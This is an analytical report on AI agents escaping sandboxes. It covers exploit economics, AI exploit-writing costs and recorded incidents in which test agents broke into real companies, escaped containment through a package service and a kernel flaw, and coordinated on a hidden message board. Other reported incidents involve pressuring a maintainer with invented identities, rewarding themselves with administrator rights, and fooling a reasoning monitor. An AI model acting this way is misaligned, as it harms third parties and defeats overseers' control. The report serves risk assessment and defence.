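About $17,300 of this pays for finding the bug and $12,700 for exploiting it. The estimate omits equipment and, more importantly, all failed searches and exploits.

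An exploit can stay useful for years after somebody pays for it. On average, an exploit lasted an estimated 6.9 years before an outsider found and disclosed the vulnerability behind it. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found only about 6 percent of the vulnerabilities in the group's stock. An attacker therefore doesn't need a steady supply of new exploits, which matters when inferring exploitability from attacks.

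### What a high price shows

In 2017, most exploits sold to governments cost between $50,000 and $100,000, and some cost up to $300,000. These prices were roughly two to ten times the estimated labour cost. Ablon and Bogart conclude that most of the price comes from scarcity and from what the exploit is worth to the buyer. The FBI, for example, reportedly paid about $1 million for a way to unlock one iPhone. Sellers also exaggerate their prices in public to raise market prices, so the quoted figures may be too high.

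Software companies pay rewards too, usually for a report of a flaw rather than a finished exploit. On two large reward platforms, payments averaged about $300 to $650 per flaw. At the top end, Apple offered up to $200,000, and Microsoft offered $100,000 for new ways to bypass its mitigations. Buyers in all these markets generally pay more for an exploit that also escapes a sandbox.

The higher payment for leaving a sandbox is good evidence that an extra boundary adds difficulty, value to the buyer, or both. But we can't tell from it how many bugs would allow an escape. A buyer might have to offer $200,000 because only one bug in a thousand is exploitable, or because one in ten is exploitable but only a few dozen people have the skill to do it. An unclaimed reward is also weak evidence of safety, because somebody with a working exploit may have sold it elsewhere. Ablon and Bogart cite an estimate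 that governments and criminals paid about ten times as much as software companies did.

Rewards for finished exploits, such as those in Google's kernelCTF programme, are more informative because each successful entry proves that a particular bug was exploitable. They still can't be used to calculate what share of bugs are exploitable, because researchers choose which bugs to work on and have an incentive to pick the promising ones.

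### Why attacks are a poor count of exploitable bugs

The share of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used is badly misleading as a conversion rate. CISA keeps a public catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities for defenders, who have good reason to fix those first.

Suppose vendors disclose 1,000 vulnerabilities in a year and a skilled team could exploit 200 of them. Attackers need only 20 to reach the systems they care about, and defenders catch them using 10. Then 20 percent of the vulnerabilities are exploitable, but only 1 percent are known to have been exploited. If attackers became twice as good at writing exploits, that 1 percent might not change.

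The RAND data support both halves of this example. Developers who sell or use exploits privately tend not to build many for the same target, because a few spares are enough. Some vulnerabilities go unused because nobody needs them. Many attacks, perhaps most, rely on flaws that vendors have fixed but users have not patched, so an attacker with an old exploit that still works has little reason to write a new one.

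Much real-world use of exploits also goes unseen. When the data ended in March 2016, the public still didn't know about more than half of the vulnerabilities behind the 207 exploits, so these were missing from the counts of both exploited and disclosed vulnerabilities. Public records can be wrong even about a known flaw. The CVE catalogue described one as a way to make a system unavailable, as a crash does, but Ablon and Bogart found that the research group had been using it to gain higher privileges.

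The share can also be too high, because lists of exploited vulnerabilities include logic errors and other flaws unrelated to memory safety, which inflate the numerator. The records do provide a minimum, since a confirmed attack proves that somebody could exploit the bug. A bug's absence from the list is weak evidence that it can't be exploited, especially if exploiting it would until recently have taken an expert several weeks. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues that AI has cut the cost of such expert attention to almost nothing. If so, bugs that nobody thought worth the trouble may soon get that attention.

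### What exploits cost AI models

The published costs for AI models are mostly what the developer charges to run the model. They leave out the cost of the work people did to build the test and check the results.

In early 2026, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on Opus 4.6's attempts at the Firefox test, or about $2,000 for each of its two successful exploits. Anthropic estimates that finding a vulnerability cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one, while RAND estimated that finding the bug cost more. Much of this difference is probably due to accounting, since Anthropic's figure includes hundreds of failed exploit attempts and RAND's includes none. But the difference also fits the test results in which models learned to find bugs well before they could exploit them.

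Even if each trial cost $100, far more than a trial with Opus 4.6 did, an exploit would cost about $140 at Mythos Preview's 72 percent success rate. The drop in cost per exploit would come entirely from the higher success rate.

Easier targets were already cheap to exploit by then. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) gave Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown bug in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, and tested them in six scenarios with different goals and mitigations. The models produced more than 40 distinct exploits, usually in less than an hour, and a full-length run cost about $30. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. In the hardest scenario, the successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50, but Heelan ran four agents in parallel and puts the true cost nearer $150.

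All 40 exploits used the same bug, so they provide no evidence about what share of bugs can be exploited. QuickJS also has less than a tenth of the code in the engines of Chrome or Firefox. The experiment is better evidence that once a bug is exploitable, mitigations may add tens of dollars to the cost of exploiting it rather than require weeks of expert work.

ExploitGym gives the most complete cost data because it reports the average cost of successful attempts and the average across all 898 tasks. The last column shows the total spending per exploit, which is the second average multiplied by 898 and divided by the number of successes. These results are with mitigations off.

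| Model | Exploits of the assigned bug | Average cost of a successful attempt | Average cost of any attempt | Total spending per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $22.99 | $34.55 | about $260 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $12.20 | $25.43 | about $420 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $8.56 | $9.02 | about $670 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | $8.08 | $21.76 | about $1,300 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | $8.64 | $3.40 | about $440 |
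| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $3.75 | $6.39 | about $1,430 |

When the cost of failed attempts is counted along with that of successful ones, GPT-5.5 goes from the most expensive model to the cheapest, because it succeeded much more often, and GLM-5.1 goes from the cheapest to the most expensive. Opus 4.7 solved fewer than half as many tasks as Opus 4.6, but each of its exploits cost about a third as much because it often gave up early. For someone with many bugs to choose from, a model that gives up early can be more useful than one that persists.

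The cost per exploit also depends on what is counted. If any bug counts, GPT-5.5 gained control in 210 tasks, which lowers the cost to about $150 each. At least 21 exploits still worked with mitigations on. Counting only those 21 raises the cost to about $1,480 each, not including the cost of the second round of attempts.

For comparison, the exploit-writing part of RAND's labour estimate was $12,700. GPT-5.5's exploits cost much less by any of these counts, but the RAND group had to make its exploits reliable enough to hand to a client. The model only had to succeed once, against an old version of the software, and it started with an input that triggered the bug.

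The figures for the Linux kernel matter more for containment. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known kernel vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025 and asked it to pick those that looked exploitable. For each of the 40 it picked, it tried to write an exploit that would raise an ordinary user's privileges, using other bugs if necessary. More than half of these attempts succeeded, so it exploited over 20 percent of the whole list. The two exploits that Anthropic has described in detail need a permission that most hardened machines don't grant, so a well-configured sandbox might have stopped them.

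Such kernel exploits cost under $2,000 each, according to *What Claude Mythos Actually Costs to Run*, a post by the vendor Liverton Security based on Anthropic's reporting. More than half of the attempts worked, so if that figure covers only successful runs and failed runs cost about the same, each working exploit would cost less than $4,000 with failures included.

The model did much worse from outside the machine. It found kernel bugs that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them. An agent in a container resembles an ordinary user on the machine more than a remote attacker, so the higher success rate from inside the machine is more relevant to a sandbox that shares its host's kernel.

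### Cheaper attempts mean more of them

Falling costs affect the number of exploits in two ways. For a fixed budget,

expected exploits = (budget ÷ cost per attempt) × share of attempts that succeed.

If attempts cost a fifth as much and are twice as likely to succeed, the same budget buys ten times as many exploits. A test that measures only the success rate would show a doubling.

Bug-finding has already grown in this way. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partner organisations used Mythos Preview on their own software and, in the first month, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Several partners reported finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Fixing the bugs has become the slow part, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By late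 May, developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source bugs Anthropic had reported. An unpatched flaw remains available to any attacker or agent that also finds it.

Heelan expects that the number of exploits a group can produce will soon depend on how much it can spend on running models rather than on how many hackers it employs. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months, making this kind of work almost a commodity.

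More spending doesn't guarantee an exploit, however. Carlini and colleagues spent almost $20,000 on the thousand OpenBSD runs, and the most serious bug they found could only crash a machine. The run that found it cost less than $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Repeated attempts on one bug also tend to fail for the same reason, so if the bug can't be exploited, more attempts won't help.

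Cheap attempts also weaken some mitigations more than others. Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an exploit tedious to write from those that impose a hard barrier. Tedious work is an obstacle when it falls to a person paid by the day, but a model can do it for a few dollars. A mitigation that worked well because expert labour was expensive may therefore protect less than past attacks suggest.

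An attacker who has to pay for each attempt will stop when the attempts cost more than they are likely to earn. In an Anthropic test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, GPT-5 spent $3,476 to produce exploits worth $3,694, a margin of only $218. An agent stuck on a task doesn't make this calculation, because its operator has already agreed to pay for the work. A long coding job can easily cost $50, as much as Heelan's hardest exploit. Whether the agent spends that money on an exploit depends on what it is trying to do.

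It also depends on whether the agent can practise. All the cheap results above come from models that could fail any number of times against a copy of the target. Heelan warns that these results are weaker evidence about attacks in which part of the search must happen on the live system, where one wrong step can end the attempt. An agent that crashes the only proxy connecting it to the outside may lose its connection and alert the operator. If it can download the same proxy and run it inside the sandbox, it can practise on that copy first.

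## Recorded containment failures by AI agents

By the autumn of 2026, four AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had confirmed that agents attacked real systems during their tests. Most of these attacks happened in tests of hacking skill, where Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers get. The cases therefore show what capable agents do under permissive conditions. In most of them, the containment boundary was already open at the start.

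### Anthropic's open connection

In each of Anthropic's four incidents, a Claude model had to retrieve a secret from a machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the secret. The four incidents consist of seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

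Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs of the same test, because the company shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

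In the first three incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the models got into systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. They did not have to escape from anything, and they used neither complex vulnerabilities nor the exploit-writing skill that ExploitGym measures.

Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and had found three cases by the next day. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic found the January case about seven months after it happened, in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

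### What the scans counted

The first review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of them attacked real organisations:

6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 1 in 23,500.

Four of the six runs repeated one test with the same name clash, so they are hardly independent. Counting those four as one incident gives three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 47,000. The review also missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including the seventh run. Adding that run to the six would mean adding the other missed runs to the denominator.

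Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It says these included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from training environments, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task). Anthropic first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and sent the 9.2 million matching transcripts (1.9 percent) to Claude for closer review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

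Seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, but most of those transcripts probably come from runs with no way to reach the internet or no reason to attack anything. A single run can also leave several transcripts if it uses subagents. The first pass looked for internet access, so it could have missed an agent that broke out of its container but went no further than the host. The scan is good evidence that serious break-ins over the internet were rare in Anthropic's testing and training, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of escape.

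Neither denominator is the number of runs in which the connection was open and the model could benefit from using it. An operator would need that number to estimate what an agent does when a network rule fails.

### The same mistake at other developers

The testing company Irregular built all four tests involved in Anthropic's incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that some of its test environments had internet access by mistake, and that models being tested took offensive actions in the real world as a result. Two other developers also had incidents in Irregular's environments.

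Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one run and found exposed login details in public repositories in the other two. A fictional company's name had again matched a real internet domain. Google said that Gemini caused no damage and stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies. *The Wall Street Journal* made the case public in September, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

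Irregular also found a case involving OpenAI's models, separate from the larger July incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which the models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that shared the fictional company's name.

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error that gave the model internet access. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

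One testing company's mistakes led to most of these cases, so their number is weak evidence of how often sandboxes elsewhere have an open connection. The cases do show that models from four developers attacked real targets after similar mistakes.

### A test with the internet open on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 took the other 17, so the other nine runs must have been among its 43.

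In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security monitoring noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm. The agents never tried to break out of their virtual machines, so none of this behaviour counts as a containment failure.

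The case is still useful because it shows what agents did when the connection was certainly open. Anthropic has a similar figure from simulating the Mythos 5 incident with a task the model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope.

| What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in Anthropic's wide scan, taking one for each run with a break-in | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
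| Runs in Anthropic's first scan with a break-in | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| All AISI runs with unsanctioned actions | 10 of 122 | 1 in 12 |
| AISI runs of Mythos 5 with unsanctioned actions | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Severely harmful action by Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation | about 80% | 4 in 5 |

The rows don't count exactly the same thing, since AISI includes failed attempts and Anthropic's simulation harmed nobody. But counting differences are unlikely to explain why the rate for Mythos 5 at AISI is about 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first scan. Most of the gap probably exists because few of the scanned runs had both an open connection and a reason to use it. The 1 in 23,500 figure is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that an agent will cross a boundary that somebody has left open.

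Newer models did better in the simulation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time.

### How OpenAI's agents got out

Of the incidents recorded here, only OpenAI's July incident involved agents breaking through a boundary that was meant to be closed and mostly was. The agents worked in containers without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted for them. Artifactory could make requests to the outside, so it was part of the boundary.

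According to OpenAI, the trouble began on 8 May, during training. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't reach, so it attacked the package service to try to get to them. It failed, but other agents succeeded later that month.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the package service |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service |
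| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the evaluation, and they let it continue |
| 4 July | The service goes down under heavy agent activity |
| 5 July | Responders discover the administrator-level compromise and take the service offline |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
| 9 July | Two agents separately gain full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox |
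| 11–13 July | Agents break into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | Agents use a known kernel flaw to take over a host machine, and a new alert starts OpenAI's investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

The package service had several previously unknown flaws. One was in how it renewed login credentials, another in how it stored copies of outside software, and a third in how it processed packages before checking that they were safe. All three were logic errors, and none required memory corruption. The service ran as its code was written, but the code accepted something it should have rejected.

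At Hugging Face, the agents used credentials that users had accidentally made public, together with flaws in the company's systems, to run commands on 41 production servers and download four private code repositories. One of the flaws was a memory-safety bug that made a server return a small amount of neighbouring memory, which gave the agents data but no control. They had already obtained production credentials through a different flaw about ten hours earlier.

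The outage on 4 July was a by-product of an intrusion already under way. It came 39 days after the agents first reached the internet and eight days after they first gained administrator access. In the exploit tests, by contrast, a crash usually comes before control is gained. The outage prompted the investigation that uncovered the unauthorised administrator, but the earlier alert had already pointed responders to the right evaluation. Evaluations resumed on 7 July after the rebuild, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

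OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face partly through stolen credentials. Its staff found two credentials in the agents' files that Hugging Face had already replaced in response to the break-in.

### Where memory corruption played a part

The kernel flaw of 19 July is the clearest example in these cases of memory corruption being used against a boundary component. AhnLab's *Linux Kernel Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53362)* classifies it as an out-of-bounds write in the kernel's networking code. The agents used it to get from one of the package service's containers to the host machine.

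By then, agents had been on the internet for eleven days and had finished with Hugging Face. They only had to adapt an exploit that somebody had already published for this flaw, so they didn't have to turn a crash into control themselves. Conversion rates for new bugs are of little use in estimating such a risk, which depends more on how quickly an operator installs kernel fixes.

OpenAI does not say what type of flaw let two agents take over the virtual machine around their sandboxes on 9 July, so it may have been memory corruption. But memory corruption alone would not have been enough to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped the second agent, which then got out through the package service.

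The agents' assignment was to exploit memory-safety bugs in ExploitGym. One did so on 19 July, using memory corruption to solve its task three minutes before responders began shutting down the evaluation. To break containment, agents mostly used flaws that did not require memory corruption.

### Tasks that may have had no solution

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, communicated through an improvised message board in the package service. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

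OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so roughly 1 to 6 percent of them used the board. That is far above Anthropic's 1 in 23,500, but OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries. Once one agent had found a method, hundreds of others could use it, so the rate per agent does not measure how often an agent would succeed alone.

The agents that first went looking for a way around their task usually had one that was impossible, because nobody could exploit the assigned bug to gain control. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22 percent. Yet 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. A task in the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one outside it:

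(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

This complicates the use of conversion rates as a measure of safety, because a bug that nobody can exploit counts as no risk. Here, agents that had to exploit such a bug to finish their task got stuck and turned to other flaws in their surroundings. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board.

In both OpenAI's and METR's accounts, the agents were pursuing a better score. OpenAI writes that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secrets that would prove success, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

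METR's investigation focused on 7 to 13 July. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They had not seen OpenAI's own report and did not check its claims.

### Which kind of accident each case was

None of these cases was an unaimed containment failure, in which an agent stumbles out without trying to get past anything.

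| Case | Boundary | Kind of accident | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (four incidents) | Open by mistake | Already-open boundary | Not needed to get out |
| Google (three companies) | Open by mistake | Already-open boundary | None; the model used passwords and exposed credentials |
| OpenAI at Irregular | Open by mistake | Already-open boundary | Not needed to get out |
| Meta | Open by mistake | Already-open boundary | Not needed to get out |
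| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Closed, except for a package service | Task-driven | Not needed to reach the internet; used later against a host |
| AISI | Open on purpose | No containment failure | Not needed |

There are eight containment failures if each of Anthropic's incidents counts separately and Google's three companies count as one case. No agent in these cases depended on memory corruption to reach the internet. One case included a confirmed use of memory corruption to get past a container, after the agents were already outside.

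Some of the deliberate attacks had unintended effects. Mythos 5 did not know that the security company existed when it published its package, and broke into the company only because the company's scanner happened to run the code. The failed attack on OpenAI's package service on 8 May accidentally left a file behind. Within days, other agents were leaving each other notes in the service.

The absence of accidental cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the agents had instructions to attack something, so they had little opportunity to break out by accident. A transcript search could also easily miss an agent that briefly corrupted a shared service without using the result.

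### Operational failure or misalignment

The developers disagree about how far to blame these incidents on the test setup and how far on misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions. On 30 July, Anthropic called its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic argued that it was reasonable for the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise because they had been told they were offline. It also pointed out that the newest of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real.

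In September, Anthropic revised that view after more experiments. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It also regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements.

The strongest evidence comes from Mythos 5, which Anthropic re-ran from points in the middle of the incident after editing what the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the signs were unmistakable. Other copies that saw individual results from the incident without the history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

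Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. A clearer prompt might therefore have prevented some of its attacks, whereas Mythos 5 might well have continued.

In Anthropic's re-runs, the research model that had stopped kept attacking from most of the points tested, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Similarly, one recorded stop cannot show that Gemini would stop reliably, although Google says that the model stopped when it recognised real companies and does not consider its behaviour misaligned.

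Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. This is compatible with blaming misalignment, since a break-in required both an open connection and a model willing to use it. But misalignment can also defeat monitoring, the next layer of protection. A monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Monitors that watch and block actions in real time reliably caught such behaviour. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

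OpenAI accepts that its agents were misaligned but attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Its own findings suggest that at least part of the cause was less unusual. During one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly probed off-limits infrastructure and were sometimes rewarded for it. In one task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received the reward. The evolutionary experiments showed the same kind of selection, acting on a blind population instead of a language model.

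AISI found that a faulty prompt caused overstepping in some runs by leading agents to think the challenge had no permitted solution, but some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed. AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether the agents thought their targets were real.

It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to everyday work. Anthropic considers it unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and its wide scan, which included many ordinary tasks, found no further serious case. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the instructions and software in its commercial products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. However, the agent that attacked the package service on 8 May was doing an everyday task, filling in a spreadsheet.

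## What the figures imply for an agent probing its sandbox

An operator estimating the risk from memory-safety bugs needs to know how many bugs in the sandbox's boundary components an agent is likely to trigger, and what share of those the agent could exploit to gain control. Nobody has published the first number. Published figures for the second range from well under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent, so the estimate depends mostly on which figure the operator uses.

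### Which bugs to compare with

Most published crashes come from ordinary libraries and applications. These crashes are a poor basis for predicting whether an agent will break out of its sandbox, because control of a program inside the sandbox gets the agent no closer to leaving it.

Kernel bugs are a closer match for any sandbox that shares its host's kernel. With mitigations on, Mythos Preview exploited 3 of the 193 kernel bugs in ExploitGym (1.6 percent) and GPT-5.5 exploited 8 (4.1 percent). But Wang and colleagues picked bugs that were severe or already exploited, and a bug that an agent hits by chance may be neither. The agents in the test also had a working trigger for the bug, an instruction to exploit it, and a way to reset the target whenever an attempt broke it. So 1.6 percent is probably too high an estimate for an accidental crash.

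Other features of the test instead lower the measured success rate. It set a two-hour limit, allowed one attempt per bug, and didn't count reading protected memory as a success unless the attempt also gained control.

A sandbox built on a virtual machine has a different boundary, and nobody has published a comparable rate for virtual machine monitors.

So 1.6 percent is a reasonable starting point for a capable agent that sets out to exploit a severe kernel bug. The rate for an agent that triggers one by accident should be lower, but no experiment shows by how much. The calculations below assume 0.01 percent, which is a tenth of the share of syzbot bugs with publicly known exploits on Linux distributions.

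### From one bug to many

Suppose that each triggered bug has the same probability *p* of ending in control, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that a single bug does not end in control is 1 − *p*, so the chance that none of *n* bugs does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For small values of *p*, this reaches 50 percent when *n* is about 0.69 ÷ *p*.

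| Conversion rate per triggered bug | Bugs needed for even odds | Chance of control within 100 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% (GPT-5.5, kernel bugs, mitigations on) | 17 | 98% |
| 1.6% (Mythos Preview, same test) | 43 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 10% |
| 0.01% | about 6,930 | 1% |

A conversion rate of 1.6 percent protects an operator only if its agents trigger few bugs. At 0.01 percent the operator looks much safer, and the actual risk is probably lower than the formula suggests. An agent that caused 6,930 kernel crashes would almost certainly be hitting the same bugs repeatedly, since Syzbot had reported only about 5,000 kernel bugs in total when Zou and colleagues compared them with known exploits. The formula counts each repeat as a new chance.

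### Why repeated crashes are not fresh chances

In a simplified example, an agent can trigger 50 bugs on a host, of which two always give it control and the other 48 never do. The average conversion rate is 4 percent, but the chance of control after 43 tries depends on how the agent spreads those tries across the bugs.

| How the agent uses its 43 tries | Chance of control |
|---|---|
| All on one bug, chosen at random | 4% |
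| A bug chosen at random each time, as the formula assumes | 83% |
| 43 different bugs | 98% |

In the first row, only the first of the 43 tries affects the outcome. In the last row, the agent fails only if both dangerous bugs are among the seven it never touches. An agent that keeps sending the same malformed request to the same service is close to the first row, while one that explores many parts of the kernel is closer to the last.

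Real test results clump in the same way. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) put models in containers with a deliberately planted weakness and told them to get out. The test, built by researchers at the University of Oxford and AISI, has 18 tasks with five runs each. Some of the weaknesses are memory-safety bugs, but many are configuration errors. A second, intact boundary surrounds each container, so a model that escapes the container is still confined.

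Opus 4.6 succeeded in 59 of its 90 runs, or 66 percent. If each run had independently had a 66 percent chance of success, the model would have failed all five runs of a task about once in 200 tasks. It failed all five in four of the 18 tasks and succeeded in all five in ten others. The record on a given task is therefore far more informative than the average for someone deciding whether to allow a sixth run of that task.

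Dependence also matters when an operator runs many agents on identical hosts. If 43 agents each hit a random bug from the list of 50, the expected number that gain control is 43 × 4 percent, or about 1.7. If they all hit the same random bug, the expected number is still 1.7, but there is a 96 percent chance that none succeeds and a 4 percent chance that all 43 do. In that second case, the operator would normally go a long time without a failure, and the first one could involve every agent.

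Agents can also learn from a failed attempt, which can raise their chance of success on the next one. In ExploitGym, they often studied the flaw they had and then looked for a better one. The formula doesn't account for this learning or for agents sharing discoveries with each other.

### What a run of zeros proves

Most operators have never seen a crash turn into control. Surgeons have a similar problem when a new operation has not yet caused a serious complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind them of a simple rule. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is

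3 ÷ *n*.

This "rule of three" follows from the formula above. A value of *p* is still fairly plausible if it would produce a clean record at least 5 percent of the time, so the largest plausible *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n*, this *p* is very close to 3 ÷ *n*.

An operator with 150 crashes and no case of control can therefore conclude only that the conversion rate is probably below 2 percent. Mythos Preview's 1.6 percent is also below that limit, so the operator can't conclude from this record that its system is safer than the kernels in ExploitGym. Lowering the limit to 0.01 percent would take 30,000 crashes with no case of control.

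Those crashes would also have to be independent. If the 150 crashes come from only five bugs, the operator has something closer to five observations, and the limit rises to about 45 percent. (With so few cases, the limit has to come from the exact equation.)

An operator can judge how much a clean record shows by checking whether testing still finds anything new. *STADS* (2018), which treats fuzzing like a biologist's search for new species, proposes estimating the probability that the next input will make the program follow a new path. In one campaign, that probability was about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. At that rate, a fuzzer running 1,000 inputs per second would still find a new path roughly every 14 hours. Similarly, if the most recent crashes still come from bugs nobody had seen before, the earlier harmless crashes are weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

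The search for vulnerabilities in a sandbox may never be complete. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, starts from a theorem that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Spring finds no reason to think that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is limited in practice, and recommends fast patching and systems that can withstand failures. The argument covers implementation and configuration flaws in general, not just memory-safety bugs, and Spring doesn't estimate how many an agent could reach or exploit. But it is a good reason not to assume that a sandbox has no vulnerabilities left because a test found none.

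A success rate of zero can also become outdated when a new model is released. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, never succeeded on eight of the 18 container tasks. Mythos Preview, announced less than five months later, solved all eight at least once. Part of the difference is that Mythos Preview was allowed to process up to 40 times as much text. Marchand and colleagues warn that a lack of successes under one such limit does not rule out a vulnerability.

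The opposite mistake is to treat the 2 percent limit as an estimate. An operator often knows more than the count, for example that nearly all the crashes were failed writes to address zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including such knowledge in the calculation, and warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. An operator who mistook the limit for the actual risk might replace a sound container system with a worse one that had not been tested enough to calculate a comparable figure.

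### Whether crashes give enough warning

The most reassuring argument from crash statistics is that the operator should notice an agent's crashes long before the agent gains control. If 98.4 percent of triggered bugs end in a crash, the agent will cause an average of about 60 crashes before it gains control.

The average is less important than what the operator does about each crash. If the operator stops the agent at the first one, the agent gets only one chance, and the risk stays at 1.6 percent however long the job would have run. If the operator reacts to only a fraction *d* of crashes, and the agent keeps triggering bugs until it either gains control or gets stopped, the chance that control comes first is

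*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*).

| Share of crashes that make the operator stop the agent | Chance of control first, at *p* = 1.6% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 1% | 62% |

This calculation again assumes independent attempts, so it overstates the danger from an agent that keeps triggering the same harmless bug. It still shows why the argument depends so much on the operator, since an alarm that staff ignore 99 times out of 100 gives almost no protection against an agent that keeps trying.

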